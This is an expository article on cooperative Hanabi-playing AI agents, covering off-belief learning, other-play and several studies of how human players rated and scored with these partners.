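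In the final survey, players said they trusted SmartBot more, but their trust ratings after individual games did not differ detectably between the agents. A direct comparison can reveal a difference that separate ratings are too noisy to show. But it also relies on memory, so one infuriating game may count for too much.

The laboratory's news article states that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent, but the paper's tests show only that participants preferred it on average.

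Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they scored higher with the other-play agent. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, one of them twice, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot at the end. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play agent, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. The participant with the highest combined total also preferred SmartBot, despite scoring 68 with the other-play agent and 54 with SmartBot. Three of these four had played with the other-play agent first, so practice would have helped their SmartBot scores.

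These players scored unusually well and may not be typical. Across all games, however, score correlated only weakly with the feeling that the team was playing well (r = 0.275) and not significantly with ratings of the agent's own play. In a later experiment with 241 people, Siu and colleagues (2025) again found that score poorly predicted which partners people liked.

### Hints that went nowhere

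The players' comments give some idea of what went wrong. After the other-play agent failed to act on several hints, one player no longer saw the point of working with it and complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another participant got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play. A third called the rule-based agent "dumb but workable" and said the other-play agent knew the rules but its moves did not fit together as teamwork.

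The laboratory's researchers say that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most, especially when a player could see no immediate benefit. Such moves also made people less willing to keep working with the agent. Self-described experts gave up on it more often than other players.

Siu and colleagues report that players often found the other-play agent undemanding because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. A low workload rating could therefore mean either that a partner was easy to understand or that the player no longer cared what the partner meant, so the even split on the workload question is not evidence that the agents were equally easy to play with.

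### Three explanations for the dislike

The other-play agent may have had sensible conventions that people did not know. Siu and colleagues point out that other-play assumes a partner who has also optimized for unfamiliar teammates, whereas people usually agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. The participants could do neither with the agent.

Some moves are mistakes under any convention, such as discarding a card that the agent should know is playable, and players can object to them without understanding the agent's habits. Such mistakes could explain the complaint about discarded information, but unfamiliar conventions could explain it equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check what the agent knew about the card and whether another move was clearly better.

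Experienced players may object to a partner that departs from established conventions, even when they could learn its style and it scores well. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a guide for online players, warns that a game is doomed if the players follow different strategies, and that people see a different strategy as ruining the game and give each other bad ratings for it. Players used to this might judge an agent by whether it follows the conventions they know as well as by its score.

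Siu and colleagues examined how players' experience related to their scores with each agent. If experts can use their knowledge with SmartBot but not with the other-play agent, experience should raise scores more with SmartBot. The correlation between self-rated experience and score was significant for SmartBot (0.247) but not for the other-play agent (0.188). They take this as support for the idea that an unpredictable partner prevents experts from relying on situations they recognise.

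The two correlations are too close to support that conclusion. They differ by about 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.16 even if every game counts as independent. One correlation can be statistically significant and the other not, even if there is no real difference between them. The published p-value for SmartBot, 0.0023, also looks like a misprint. The other two p-values in the same analysis imply 84 games per agent, and a correlation of 0.247 in 84 games gives a p-value of about 0.024. Experience had no significant effect on score in the fuller mixed-effects model.

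Experience made a much clearer difference to the ratings. Experts and novices rated SmartBot about equally, but experts rated the other-play agent lower than novices did on all five statements where the interaction between experience and agent was significant. The effect size was 0.752 standard deviations for team play and above 1 for teamwork, comfort, the player's understanding of the agent and the agent's understanding of the player.

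These comparisons treat each person's three ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence. In the worst case, each person would give the same rating three times, leaving only 29 independent observations. The t values would then shrink by a factor of about 1.7. For the four larger differences, they would fall from 5.1–5.9 to 2.9–3.4, which would still be hard to explain by chance. The difference for team play would be borderline.

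All three explanations predict this pattern, because experts have more conventions for the agent to violate, are better at spotting blunders and have had longer to grow attached to their own style. The ratings are evidence against the idea that the agent's moves were so obviously bad that everyone disliked them equally. Some high scorers still preferred SmartBot, so poor results were not the only source of dislike, but the other cause could have been confusion, blunders or attachment.

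Some of the researchers' proposed changes would help to separate the explanations. Siu and colleagues suggest a logic filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. If ratings rose when only those moves were removed, visible errors would have been part of the problem. Allen suggests letting people ask the agent why it made a move, and expects that an explanation would restore trust without changing how the agent plays. If it did, that would point to unfamiliar conventions. Experts who understood the agent, saw no blunders and still disliked it would be the best evidence of attachment.

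### A person, Piers and Rainbow

A larger study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), also found that people preferred a rule-based agent to a learned one, though the learned agent was not trained with other-play. The study tested two new questionnaires and extended a pilot reported in *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024).

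Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with an agent trained with the Rainbow learning algorithm. Piers comes from *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) and follows simple rules such as "tell the next player about a playable card" and "discard a card that can no longer be played". It is much weaker than SmartBot, averaging 17.3 in self-play compared with SmartBot's 23.0 in the survey by Siu and colleagues.

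After the two games with each partner, the students rated how cooperative it was and how much they had felt like a team. The teaming questionnaire has separate parts for the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the player's own contribution. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Average rating | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
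| Teaming, all items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Players rated Rainbow far below Piers on cooperativity (t = 11.39, effect size 1.22). Piers and human partners differed only slightly on cooperativity (p = 0.021, effect size 0.23) and not significantly on teaming. On the item closest to predictability, Piers and the human partners both averaged 3.7, and Rainbow averaged 2.3. The students rated their own contribution about equally with every partner, so the combined teaming score understates how poorly they thought of Rainbow.

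Before the students filled in the questionnaires, Attig and colleagues told them whether they had played with a person or an artificial agent. This may have affected the comparison between people and agents, but it cannot explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were artificial. The researchers have not yet related the ratings to game results, which they leave to future work, so the gap might partly reflect lower scores with Rainbow.

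Participants in the eight-person pilot had given similar cooperativity ratings, 3.58 for Piers and 2.43 for the learned agent. Fukushima and colleagues cite these figures and describe the learned agent as designed for zero-shot coordination, which conflicts with the 2026 account that the agent, Rainbow, learned Hanabi by playing with Piers.

Rainbow trained with Piers, a partner whose rules came from human play, but it only had to learn which moves got a good response from Piers, not how to play like a person. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with partners they had trained with, although one training partner produced a much more general policy. In a companion paper, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) found that such agents did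 not score well with copies of themselves.

Rainbow was trained so differently that its ratings are weak evidence about other-play, but they are relevant to the role of expertise. The ten novices in Siu and colleagues' study rated its two agents about equally. Attig and colleagues recruited students through their university for course credit, not for skill at Hanabi, and these students rated Rainbow far below Piers. Most of them probably weren't attached to expert conventions, so people without that attachment can evidently still dislike a learned partner, at least when it has learned to play with only one other agent.

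## How off-belief learning builds conventions from literal information

Other-play removes codes tied to particular colours, but an other-play agent can still learn that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". All such codes come from the conclusions an agent draws from its partner's choice of one move over another. *Off-belief learning* (OBL), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, targets those conclusions. It first produces an agent that infers almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal content, then uses that agent as the starting point for others that infer more, one level at a time.

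### Assumptions about the past and the future

Training starts from a fixed policy π₀ and produces a new policy π₁. (The subscripts now number policies, whereas in the other-play formulas they numbered players.) On each turn, the agent's choice follows from three steps:

1. List the full histories τ of the game, hidden cards included, that fit what player i has seen so far, written τⁱ. Weight each one by its probability if π₀ had chosen every past move. These weights are the belief B_π₀(τ | τⁱ).
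2. For each available action, work out the expected score if the player takes it and everyone follows π₁ from then on.
3. Take the action with the best expected score.

The value of a position under these assumptions is

V^(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = E over τ ~ B_π₀(τⁱ) of [ V^(π₁)(τ) ]

V^(π₁)(τ) is the expected remaining score when both players follow π₁ from history τ onward. Hu and colleagues call the left-hand side a *counterfactual* value, because π₀ did not really play the earlier moves. The value of a single action a is similar:

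Q(a | τⁱ) = E over τ ~ B_π₀(τⁱ) of [ R(s, a) + V^(π₁)(τ′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward the action earns at once in the current state s, and τ′ is the history after it.

Suppose π₀ moves at random, and Ana hints "green" at Ben's green 2 while the green stack is at 1. A random player might have given that hint whatever the card's rank, so Ben learns only that the card is green. Playing it would fail seven times in nine, so he does something else. Ana expects Ben to follow π₁ and take her hints literally, so if she wants him to play the card, she has to hint "2" as well. She still chooses her hints to inform him, but they communicate only what they literally reveal.

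### Why a random π₀ leaves only literal content

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history given what player i has seen is proportional to

P(τ) × ∏ P(oⁱ | τ) × ∏ π₀(a | partner's view in τ)

The first factor comes from the shuffle, and the second covers the player's observations, such as which cards a hint pointed to. Only the third depends on how the partner chooses moves. If π₀ picks each action with the same probability whatever cards it sees, the third factor is the same for every history and cancels out, leaving the grounded belief. Hu and colleagues prove that OBL then yields an optimal grounded policy, meaning the best policy for a team whose members draw no inferences from one another's choices.

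The proof works for any π₀ that ignores private information, even one that always makes the same move. Hu and colleagues chose random play because it produces more varied games to learn from.

The cancellation is slightly inexact in Hanabi because a hint must match at least one card. A hand with five colours and five ranks allows ten hints, while a hand with two colours and two ranks allows four. If both hands contain a green card, a player choosing at random among legal moves is more likely to say "green" to the second, so the hint carries a little information about the other cards. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a partner that picked at random among legal hints, and found that plays failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content. The first level of OBL therefore departs only very slightly from the literal meaning of hints.

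In OBL, the grounded belief determines the value of each action during training, so agents gain nothing from a code that contradicts it. Hu and colleagues rule out the simpler approach of giving the grounded belief to an ordinary self-play agent as an extra input, because two such agents could still agree on private codes and ignore the input's intended meaning.

### The cat-or-dog game

Hu and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a small signalling game, much like the one Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models. Ana sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Ben cannot see it. Ana can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Ben sees the animal, or quit for 1 point. If she does not quit, Ben can either quit for 0.5 points or guess the animal, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

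Agents trained by self-play learn a code such as "on means cat", which earns 10 points every time, with no points deducted for sending the signal. The opposite code works just as well, so separate training runs can produce agents with different codes. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairings earned +10 and the rest −10, for an average of about zero.

With OBL and a random π₀, Ben instead interprets the light as if Ana had acted at random. She would then be as likely to switch it on for a cat as for a dog, so a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. Quitting is worth 0.5, so he quits. For Ana, the light is therefore worth 0.5, quitting at once is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, because Ben will then guess correctly. She removes it, and the pair earns 5 points whether or not the two agents come from the same run.

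The assumption about the partner's future play matters as much as the one about past play. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model of reasoning from behavioural economics, the first-level player assumes that the partner always acts at random. If Ben picked at random among his three options, he would average about 0.17 points, so spending points to show him the animal would produce a net loss of nearly 5. Ana would do best to quit for 1 point, as the first-level agents did in the experiment. Higher-level agents went straight to incompatible light codes and never discovered the barrier. Hu and colleagues had already tried cognitive hierarchies and the related *k-level reasoning* in Hanabi in their 2020 work on other-play, but neither achieved high cross-play scores.

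### One solution, without a list of symmetries

Self-play has many solutions because it is circular. A hint's meaning depends on when partners give it, which in turn depends on its meaning. OBL removes this circularity by using π₀ to fix the meaning of past moves in advance.

Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. The proof works backward from the end of the game, when no reward remains to be earned. The values at each earlier turn depend only on the fixed belief and the values already found for later turns, so they are determined all the way back to the first turn. Two runs could still break ties between equally good actions differently. To avoid this, the formal version of OBL chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T) for some small "temperature" T, which gives equally good actions equal probability. Two designers who start from the same π₀ and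 T must then end up with identical agents, so cross-play equals self-play.

Uniqueness also ensures that the OBL solution respects colour symmetry. Permuting the colours changes neither random play nor the rules of Hanabi, so if π₁ is the OBL solution, its recoloured version must be a solution too. Since there is only one solution, the two are identical. The same argument applies to every later level.

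Other-play, by contrast, requires the designer to supply the game's symmetries. That is easy in Hanabi, but Cui and colleagues note that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general. Other-play would also choose the barrier in the cat-or-dog game if the designer specified that cats and dogs are interchangeable. In Hanabi, though, a first-level OBL agent cannot learn the fifth-card code that other-play permits, because the literal content of a hint about the second card gives the player no reason to play the fifth.

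The method assumes that the partner has been playing at random, which is false, and the agent loses useful evidence by ignoring the partner's reasons for acting. Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ in self-play still scores at most t_max × T/e below π₀, where t_max is the greatest possible number of turns and e is about 2.718. If repeating the procedure eventually stops changing the policy, the assumption about the past becomes true, and they show that neither player could then gain more than that same amount by switching to another strategy.

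### Learning from imagined hands

Hanabi has far too many histories to apply these formulas directly. Random players like π₀ rarely reach the positions that good players do, so letting π₀ play the opening of each game and training π₁ on what follows would seldom cover those positions. Hu and colleagues therefore train two networks.

The first is a *belief model*. It learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen, one card at a time from the oldest to the newest. The second network estimates the value of each action and so defines π₁. It learns from its own games, but with a detour on every turn:

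1. The software draws a substitute hand for the player about to move from the belief model and creates a copy of the game with that hand in it.
2. The player's move takes effect in both the real game and the copy.
3. In the copy, the partner sees the substitute hand and replies according to the current π₁.
4. The points from both moves, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn in the copy, become the training target for the original move.

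Hu and colleagues call this detour a *fictitious transition*. The real game then carries on with the real cards.

Suppose Ana hints "green" only when Ben's green card is playable. In ordinary self-play, Ben would play such cards, score points and learn that "green" means "play this card". In OBL, his real card may be the green 2, but about seven in nine of the cards substituted for it are other green cards, and playing one of those loses a life. The training target for playing the card therefore reflects only the literal meaning of "green", however consistent Ana's hints are.

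### How levels 2 to 4 bring inference back

This process produces the level-1 policy. To get level 2, Hu and colleagues run the process again with level 1 as π₀. A level-2 agent therefore interprets its partner's past moves as those of a player who reads hints literally but chooses them sensibly. Level 3 assumes a level-2 partner in the same way, and level 4 a level-3 partner.

A level-1 Ana needs two hints to get Ben to play his green 2, and she can give them in either order. Hu and colleagues found that she starts with the hint that, on public information alone, gives the higher probability that her partner has a playable card. If only the green 1 has been played, two of the nine remaining green cards are playable (22%). Of the ten 2s, only the two green ones are playable (20%), so she would hint "green" first.

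She would have less reason to spend a token on a green 4. Suppose she were seven times as likely to hint "green" when the card is a 2 as when it is any other green card. A level-2 Ben would then put the chance that his card is playable at

(2 × 7) / (2 × 7 + 7 × 1) = 2/3

instead of 2/9. If he plays on that basis, one hint does the work of two. A level-2 Ana would also learn to avoid hinting "green" at cards she doesn't want Ben to play yet, so the hint becomes even more informative at level 3. The numbers are illustrative, but Hu and colleagues describe the same process in their agents: the belief model picks up regularities in level 1's hints, the next level exploits them, and further levels reinforce them.

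This is how OBL arrives at the familiar rule that a hinted card is playable. Fukushima and Puphal examined the released agents, including a fifth level that does not appear in the 2021 results. Cards played straight after a colour hint about them made up 18.1% of level 1's plays and 40.4% of level 5's. The convention is no longer grounded information, but it can be traced to the literal usefulness of the hint, unlike a code that arose by chance in a self-play run.

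Level-2 agents can also learn from the moves a partner doesn't make. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent can infer that the partner sees a reason against it.

### Where the guarantees stop

The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If both choose at once, as in the lever games, there is no past move to reinterpret, so OBL reduces to self-play and can settle on any of several equally good levers. A designer can restore uniqueness by putting the choices in an artificial order, hiding the first player's move and having the second assume that π₀ made it. But the order can affect the result, so independent designers would also have to agree on the order.

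Hanabi is turn-based, but the networks only approximate the theory, and their training target uses the highest-rated action instead of the temperature rule, so the proof does not strictly apply to these agents. Errors can build up from one level to the next. In the cat-or-dog game, level 1 almost never uses the light, which leaves little data about what a level-1 player would mean by it. The light should remain uninformative in theory, but in the experiments small errors grew until separate runs disagreed at higher levels.

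In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues measured a related weakness in the belief model. The model learns from games played by one level but must predict hands in games played by the next. The difference is greatest at level 1, where the model has trained only on games between random players, who score close to zero, but must predict hands in games that score about 20 points. Cui and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by giving teams two lives and letting impossible predicted hands corrupt the imagined games. The average cross-play score at level 1 was then 16.71, and it rose to 21.15 when they also trained the belief model on the kinds of positions the new policy reached.

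Approximation error lowered scores only slightly in the standard three-life game. The cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. When both networks trained on more varied games, the level 5 score was 24.30. Approximation error is therefore a poor explanation for any large failure with outside partners in the standard game.

OBL also needs a simulator that can set up a game with an imagined hand, which Cui and colleagues list as a disadvantage compared with k-level reasoning. The method has no way to revise its assumptions about a partner during a game. If Ana's first six colour hints all point to playable cards, a person would probably trust the seventh, but a level-1 agent is trained to treat it like the first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to one another and invent conventions as they play, and conclude that capturing this will take fundamentally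 new methods.

Experienced players often hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one. Off-belief learning may also be limited in learning this convention. Fukushima and Puphal found that level-5 agents rarely play a card after such a hint. One interpretation they suggest is that a hierarchy built on a fixed starting policy may be unable to express that kind of message.

### How the levels scored

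Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level and compared them with five new other-play agents that used the same network design and the auxiliary task. Each pairing played 5,000 games under strict scoring. Rank Bot and Color Bot, from the earlier comparison, signal playable cards mainly by rank and colour, respectively. Clone Bot is a human proxy. The table gives average scores, with standard errors for three of the columns.

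| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Other-play | 24.14 ± 0.03 | 21.77 ± 0.68 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 ± 0.48 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 ± 0.07 | 20.85 ± 0.03 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 ± 0.03 | 23.24 ± 0.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 ± 0.14 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 ± 0.01 | 23.68 ± 0.05 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 ± 0.28 |
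| OBL level 4 | 24.10 ± 0.01 | 23.76 ± 0.06 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 ± 0.16 |

Level 1 averages almost 21 points with essentially no conventions, which is surprisingly high for a game with so few hints. Levels 2 to 4 add inference that raises the self-play score by another 3.2 points. Agents from separate OBL runs also score almost as well with each other (cross-play) as in self-play, as the theory predicts. The gap is 0.07 points at level 1 and 0.34 at level 4, compared with 2.4 for other-play.

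The cards that level 1 plays are further evidence that it relies on literal information. In more than 60% of its plays, the agent knows both the colour and the rank of the card. In about 28% it knows only the rank, and Hu and colleagues inspected these plays and found that the cards were safe whatever their colour, such as a 1 early in the game. The agent also plays a few cards it knows nothing about. It hints so often that it runs short of hint tokens, and late in the game it sometimes risks a spare life by playing a new card, though it stops when it has one life left. Higher levels play fewer fully known cards, and by level 4 the agent knows only the colour of about half the partly known cards it plays and only the rank of the rest.

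The results with Rank Bot and Color Bot are more mixed. Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents, so other-play's score of 22.81 with it is weak evidence of how well other-play works with unfamiliar partners. As the OBL level increases, the score with Color Bot keeps rising, while the score with Rank Bot peaks at level 2 and then falls by 1.5 points. The later levels apparently commit more to colour conventions, which helps with Color Bot and hurts with Rank Bot, so a method with a single solution can still suit some partners better than others.

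### Clone Bot stands in for people

Hu and colleagues trained Clone Bot by behavioural cloning on 240,954 two-player games from Board Game Arena. Shuffling the colours in the training data raised its average self-play score from 19.93 to 21.01, and they kept the version that scored best in self-play. In each position, Clone Bot makes the move it predicts a person would be most likely to make.

Level 1 scores 5.0 points more than other-play when paired with Clone Bot, even though it scores 3.2 points less when each agent plays with a copy of itself. With Clone Bot, having almost no conventions was better than having strong ones that the partner didn't share. Level 2 adds another 2.5 points, and levels 3 and 4 together add only 0.7. That small gain is doubtful, because the conference version of the paper reports slightly different Clone Bot scores for levels 1 to 4 (13.80, 15.61, 16.02 and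 16.00), with no improvement from level 3 to level 4. Both versions agree on the large differences.

In three-player games the advantage was smaller. Other-play averaged 12.18 with Clone Bot, and the best OBL result was 14.09, at level 2.

K-level reasoning can reach scores similar to OBL's. Cui and colleagues revived it by training all the levels at the same time, then training a final agent to play well with all of them, mainly the top two. This agent averaged 16.59 with a similar Clone Bot. That is higher than the 16.00 they cite for OBL level 4 but lower than the revised score of 16.76. Their Clone Bot also learned from a somewhat different number of games, so the two methods are best treated as about equal. Cui and colleagues suggest that partners whose behaviour keeps changing during training are harder to interpret, which pushes an agent to rely on grounded information. If so, the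 two methods may succeed for a similar reason.

Some of the points lost with Clone Bot may come from its own mistakes as a proxy for human players. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues attributed only 663 of 6,144 bombed-out games between level-4 agents and Clone Bot, about 11%, to the OBL agent. Clone Bot may have blundered in positions that seldom arise between people, or it may have misread the OBL agent's hints. A person might have recovered from either problem, or might have made different mistakes.

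Hu and colleagues describe the results of their 2021 paper as state of the art in human-AI coordination, but they did not test their agents with people. The experiments support only a claim about playing with a model that imitates players from one website. They also predicted that OBL would probably do much better than other-play with real humans. Siu and colleagues later tested both kinds of agent with 241 live players, who gave the OBL-based agents some of the highest teamwork ratings.

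## How 241 people rated off-belief and other-play partners

Hu and colleagues had tested off-belief learning only with other programs, including one that imitated human players. In 2025, Siu and colleagues had 241 people play with off-belief agents, other-play, SmartBot and several other agents. People rated the off-belief agents among the best and scored higher with them than with other-play.

Beyond ranking agents, Siu and colleagues looked for properties that researchers can measure in games between programs and that predict whether people will like an agent. Designers could reward those properties during training as a substitute for human opinion, since an agent trains for far more games than people could comment on.

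### Two partners out of eight

Participants played on a website. They watched a video about the rules and the interface, then answered questions about screenshots of game positions. The site explained the correct answer after each question, and the researchers screened out people who got too many wrong. Everyone else rated how familiar they already were with Hanabi.

Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another, and knew the agents only as the first bot and the second bot. Siu and colleagues randomized which agents each person played with and in what order, and paid people according to their scores. They analysed only the last three games with each agent, so everyone had one game to get used to a new partner.

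During play, people could press a button to flag a questionable move by the bot. After each set of games, they rated statements such as "The bot and I have good teamwork" and completed a six-item teamwork scale. At the end, they compared the two bots, for example on which one they preferred and which they trusted more.

Three of the eight agents were off-belief agents, from levels 1, 2 and 4. Level 1 reads hints almost literally, and each higher level interprets its partner's past moves as if the level below had made them. The other-play agent, included as a reference point, was of the same SAD+AUX+OP type as in the 2021 study. SmartBot also returned, along with HolmesBot, a simpler program from the same series that will risk spare lives. RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random, served as the low baseline.

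The eighth agent used Any-Play, a training method by Keane Lucas and Ross Allen, who also worked on both of these human studies. Any-Play adds a reward for diversity to standard training, so an agent must cope with more than one style of play. *Any-Play* (2022) proposed between-method cross-play as a formal test, because agents tuned for self-play or same-method cross-play may be undesirable partners outside the laboratory. Siu and colleagues chose the agent for its high score on that test. They also noted that its training resembles a method that had worked well with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

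Agents trained on human games are missing from the line-up, because their developers had not released the models.

### The ranking changed when people joined

Before recruiting participants, Siu and colleagues had a larger pool of agents play with one another, 125 games per pairing. The table gives the average scores of the eight agents that people later played with. SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot have no same-method result because they have no separately trained versions.

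| Agent | Self-play | Same-method cross-play | Between-method cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OBL level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

The off-belief agents outscored both other-play and Any-Play with human partners. In the last column, however, other-play and Any-Play each beat the best off-belief agent by more than a point. A designer who relied on that column to choose an agent for human partners would have picked one of those two.

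One likely reason is that an average over the pool measures how well an agent plays with those particular programs, and several of them were closely related to the other-play agent. They included SAD agents with and without the auxiliary task, versions of SAD with different network designs, and two simpler learners from the same 2019 project. Shared habits raise an agent's score whenever it is paired with a related program, but a human partner may have none of those habits.

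*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another set of agents. An other-play agent cooperated surprisingly well with an agent that had the same underlying design but no other-play training. The paper's new agent, R3D2, worked best with off-belief partners. Off-belief learning would therefore have done better in a pool full of agents like R3D2, whereas other-play does better in a pool full of SAD relatives.

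The averages also combine very uneven results. Level 4's between-method scores averaged 13.5 points with a standard deviation of 8.2, the widest spread of the eight. It did well with some partners and terribly with others, and the mean doesn't show which group people resemble.

It's harder to establish that the off-belief agents did better *because* of how they interpret past moves, since the agents also differed in other ways. Other-play and Any-Play had learned the auxiliary task, and according to Siu and colleagues they also combined the learned policy with a search heuristic, which the off-belief agents did not do.

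People also played with only one trained copy of each agent. This matters more for other-play and Any-Play, where another training run might have suited people better or worse, than for off-belief learning, whose runs are almost interchangeable.

### Is literal play enough?

Level 1 has almost no conventions, so comparing it with levels 2 and 4 can test whether people need more than a partner that takes hints at face value.

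A literal partner never acts on private conventions, but it often needs two hints when one would be enough. Its own hints can also mislead a person who assumes that hinted cards are playable. For example, it may point out a green 4 because the information will be useful later, and the person will then play the card and lose a life.

In tests without people, agents scored better with at least one step of inference. Level 2 scored 2.3 points more than level 1 in between-method cross-play, but level 4 lost more than half of that gain. With Clone Bot, which imitates human players, the gain from level 1 to level 2 was also much larger than any later change.

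Recorded human games support the same conclusion. For each kind of situation, Fukushima and Puphal calculated how much less often plays failed than the literal content of the hints would predict, for people and for each off-belief level. In situations where people and agents use similar conventions, level 1 differed from people by an average of 15.9 percentage points and level 2 by 4.1. Level 5 was another 2.4 points closer, but the 95% interval for that improvement was −0.6 to 3.5, so level 5 may be no closer than level 2.

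These games came from a website whose players publish and teach their conventions, so they are weak evidence about beginners. Similar habits also don't guarantee good teamwork, but they are a reason to expect that an experienced player would find level 2 much easier to play with than level 1, and would notice less difference from level 2 onward.

Agents that infer more also lose fewer lives to failed plays, at least when they share the same conventions, even though their plays look much riskier. Fukushima and colleagues found that, judged only on literal information, the cards level 1 plays have a 7.8% chance of failing, compared with 24.1% for level 5. Subtracting their measured gaps between predicted and actual failures gives actual failure rates of about 6.2% for level 1 and 2.4% for level 5.

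The live experiment alone can't establish the order of the levels. The 241 participants produced 482 sets of ratings, or about 60 per agent if they were evenly split. With that many, the 95% interval for the difference between two agents' average ratings extends about 0.36 standard deviations either way. The experiment should therefore detect a large penalty for purely literal play, but it could easily miss a modest difference between levels 2 and 4.

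I think the evidence gives fairly strong support for adding some inference to grounded play but weak support for going beyond level 2.

### What went with a good rating

Siu and colleagues looked for predictors of people's ratings by correlating the ratings with various measures of the agents. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities follow a straight line exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for.

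The results depend heavily on whether RandomBot is included. It discards cards it could know to be playable about eight times as often as the next worst agent, and it accounts for about 86% of the variation in that measure across the eight agents. A correlation that includes RandomBot mostly confirms that people dislike a partner who moves at random, so the figures without it are more useful.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Share of variation |
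|---|---:|---:|
| Score with people | 0.203 | 4.1% |
| Same-method cross-play | 0.234 | 5.5% |
| Between-method cross-play | 0.047 (not significant) | 0.2% |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.200 | 4.0% |

All of these are weak. According to the paper's abstract, action diversity, strategic dominance and the ability to team with other AI predict preferences better than the final score does. With RandomBot excluded, that claim is hard to support, at least for the measures in the table, where same-method cross-play is ahead of score by only 0.03, the discard measure is level with score, and between-method cross-play is far behind.

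Between-method cross-play could still be related to ratings despite its near-zero result. Other-play and Any-Play score highest on that measure, the off-belief agents are in the middle, and the two hand-written bots score lowest. If people like the agents in the middle best, ratings rise and then fall as the measure increases, and a straight line fitted to them can be almost flat.

People may care more about the score than the correlation of 0.203 suggests. A score over three games depends a good deal on the shuffles and the person's own skill, as well as on the partner. People also gave their ratings after four games, but the analysis left out the first, so a disastrous first game could lower a rating without affecting the score. The off-belief agents did better than the other-play and Any-Play agents on both score and ratings, so the score can still be useful for choosing between agents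 even if it is a poor guide to one person's opinion of one partner.

### Do people punish obvious mistakes?

Siu and colleagues borrowed a term from game theory to measure mistakes that no hidden convention can justify. A *dominated* move leaves the player worse off whatever the others do. The team applied this definition to each move alone, without trying to work out the rest of the game.

They counted two such mistakes: discarding a card known to be playable and playing one known to be unplayable. They also counted one good move, playing a card known to be playable. The table gives the frequencies in games between programs, converted to percentages.

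| Agent | Discards known playable card | Plays known unplayable card | Plays known playable card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OBL level 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| OBL level 2 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| OBL level 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Other-play | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Any-Play | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| SmartBot | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| HolmesBot | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| RandomBot | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

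Agents that made more of the bad discards tended to get lower ratings (correlation −0.200). A natural explanation is that people saw the mistakes and marked the agent down. Attig and colleagues treated it as established that people penalize dominated moves, and used this to predict that people would rate the Rainbow agent poorly.

But agents other than RandomBot make these discards extremely rarely. A player makes roughly 30 moves in a full game. If the percentages are shares of an agent's moves, SmartBot would make this mistake about once in eight games and other-play about once in 30 games. A person who played four games with other-play would probably not see it. The mistake may happen more often with human partners, whose hints differ from a program's, but at rates close to these it cannot be the main reason people liked one learned agent more than another.

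These figures also bear on the 2021 complaint that other-play threw away what the player had told it. Other-play makes the unambiguous version of that mistake only about a quarter as often as SmartBot, the partner people preferred. More likely, the player had used a convention to mark a card as playable, and the agent, which knew only the card's colour or rank, did not interpret the hint that way. If so, unfamiliar conventions explain the complaint better than plain blunders do, though nobody has checked the actual moves.

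RandomBot and HolmesBot have the lowest rates of playing known unplayable cards. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bots' games ending so early that the situation seldom comes up. A low rate can therefore reflect losing quickly rather than playing carefully.

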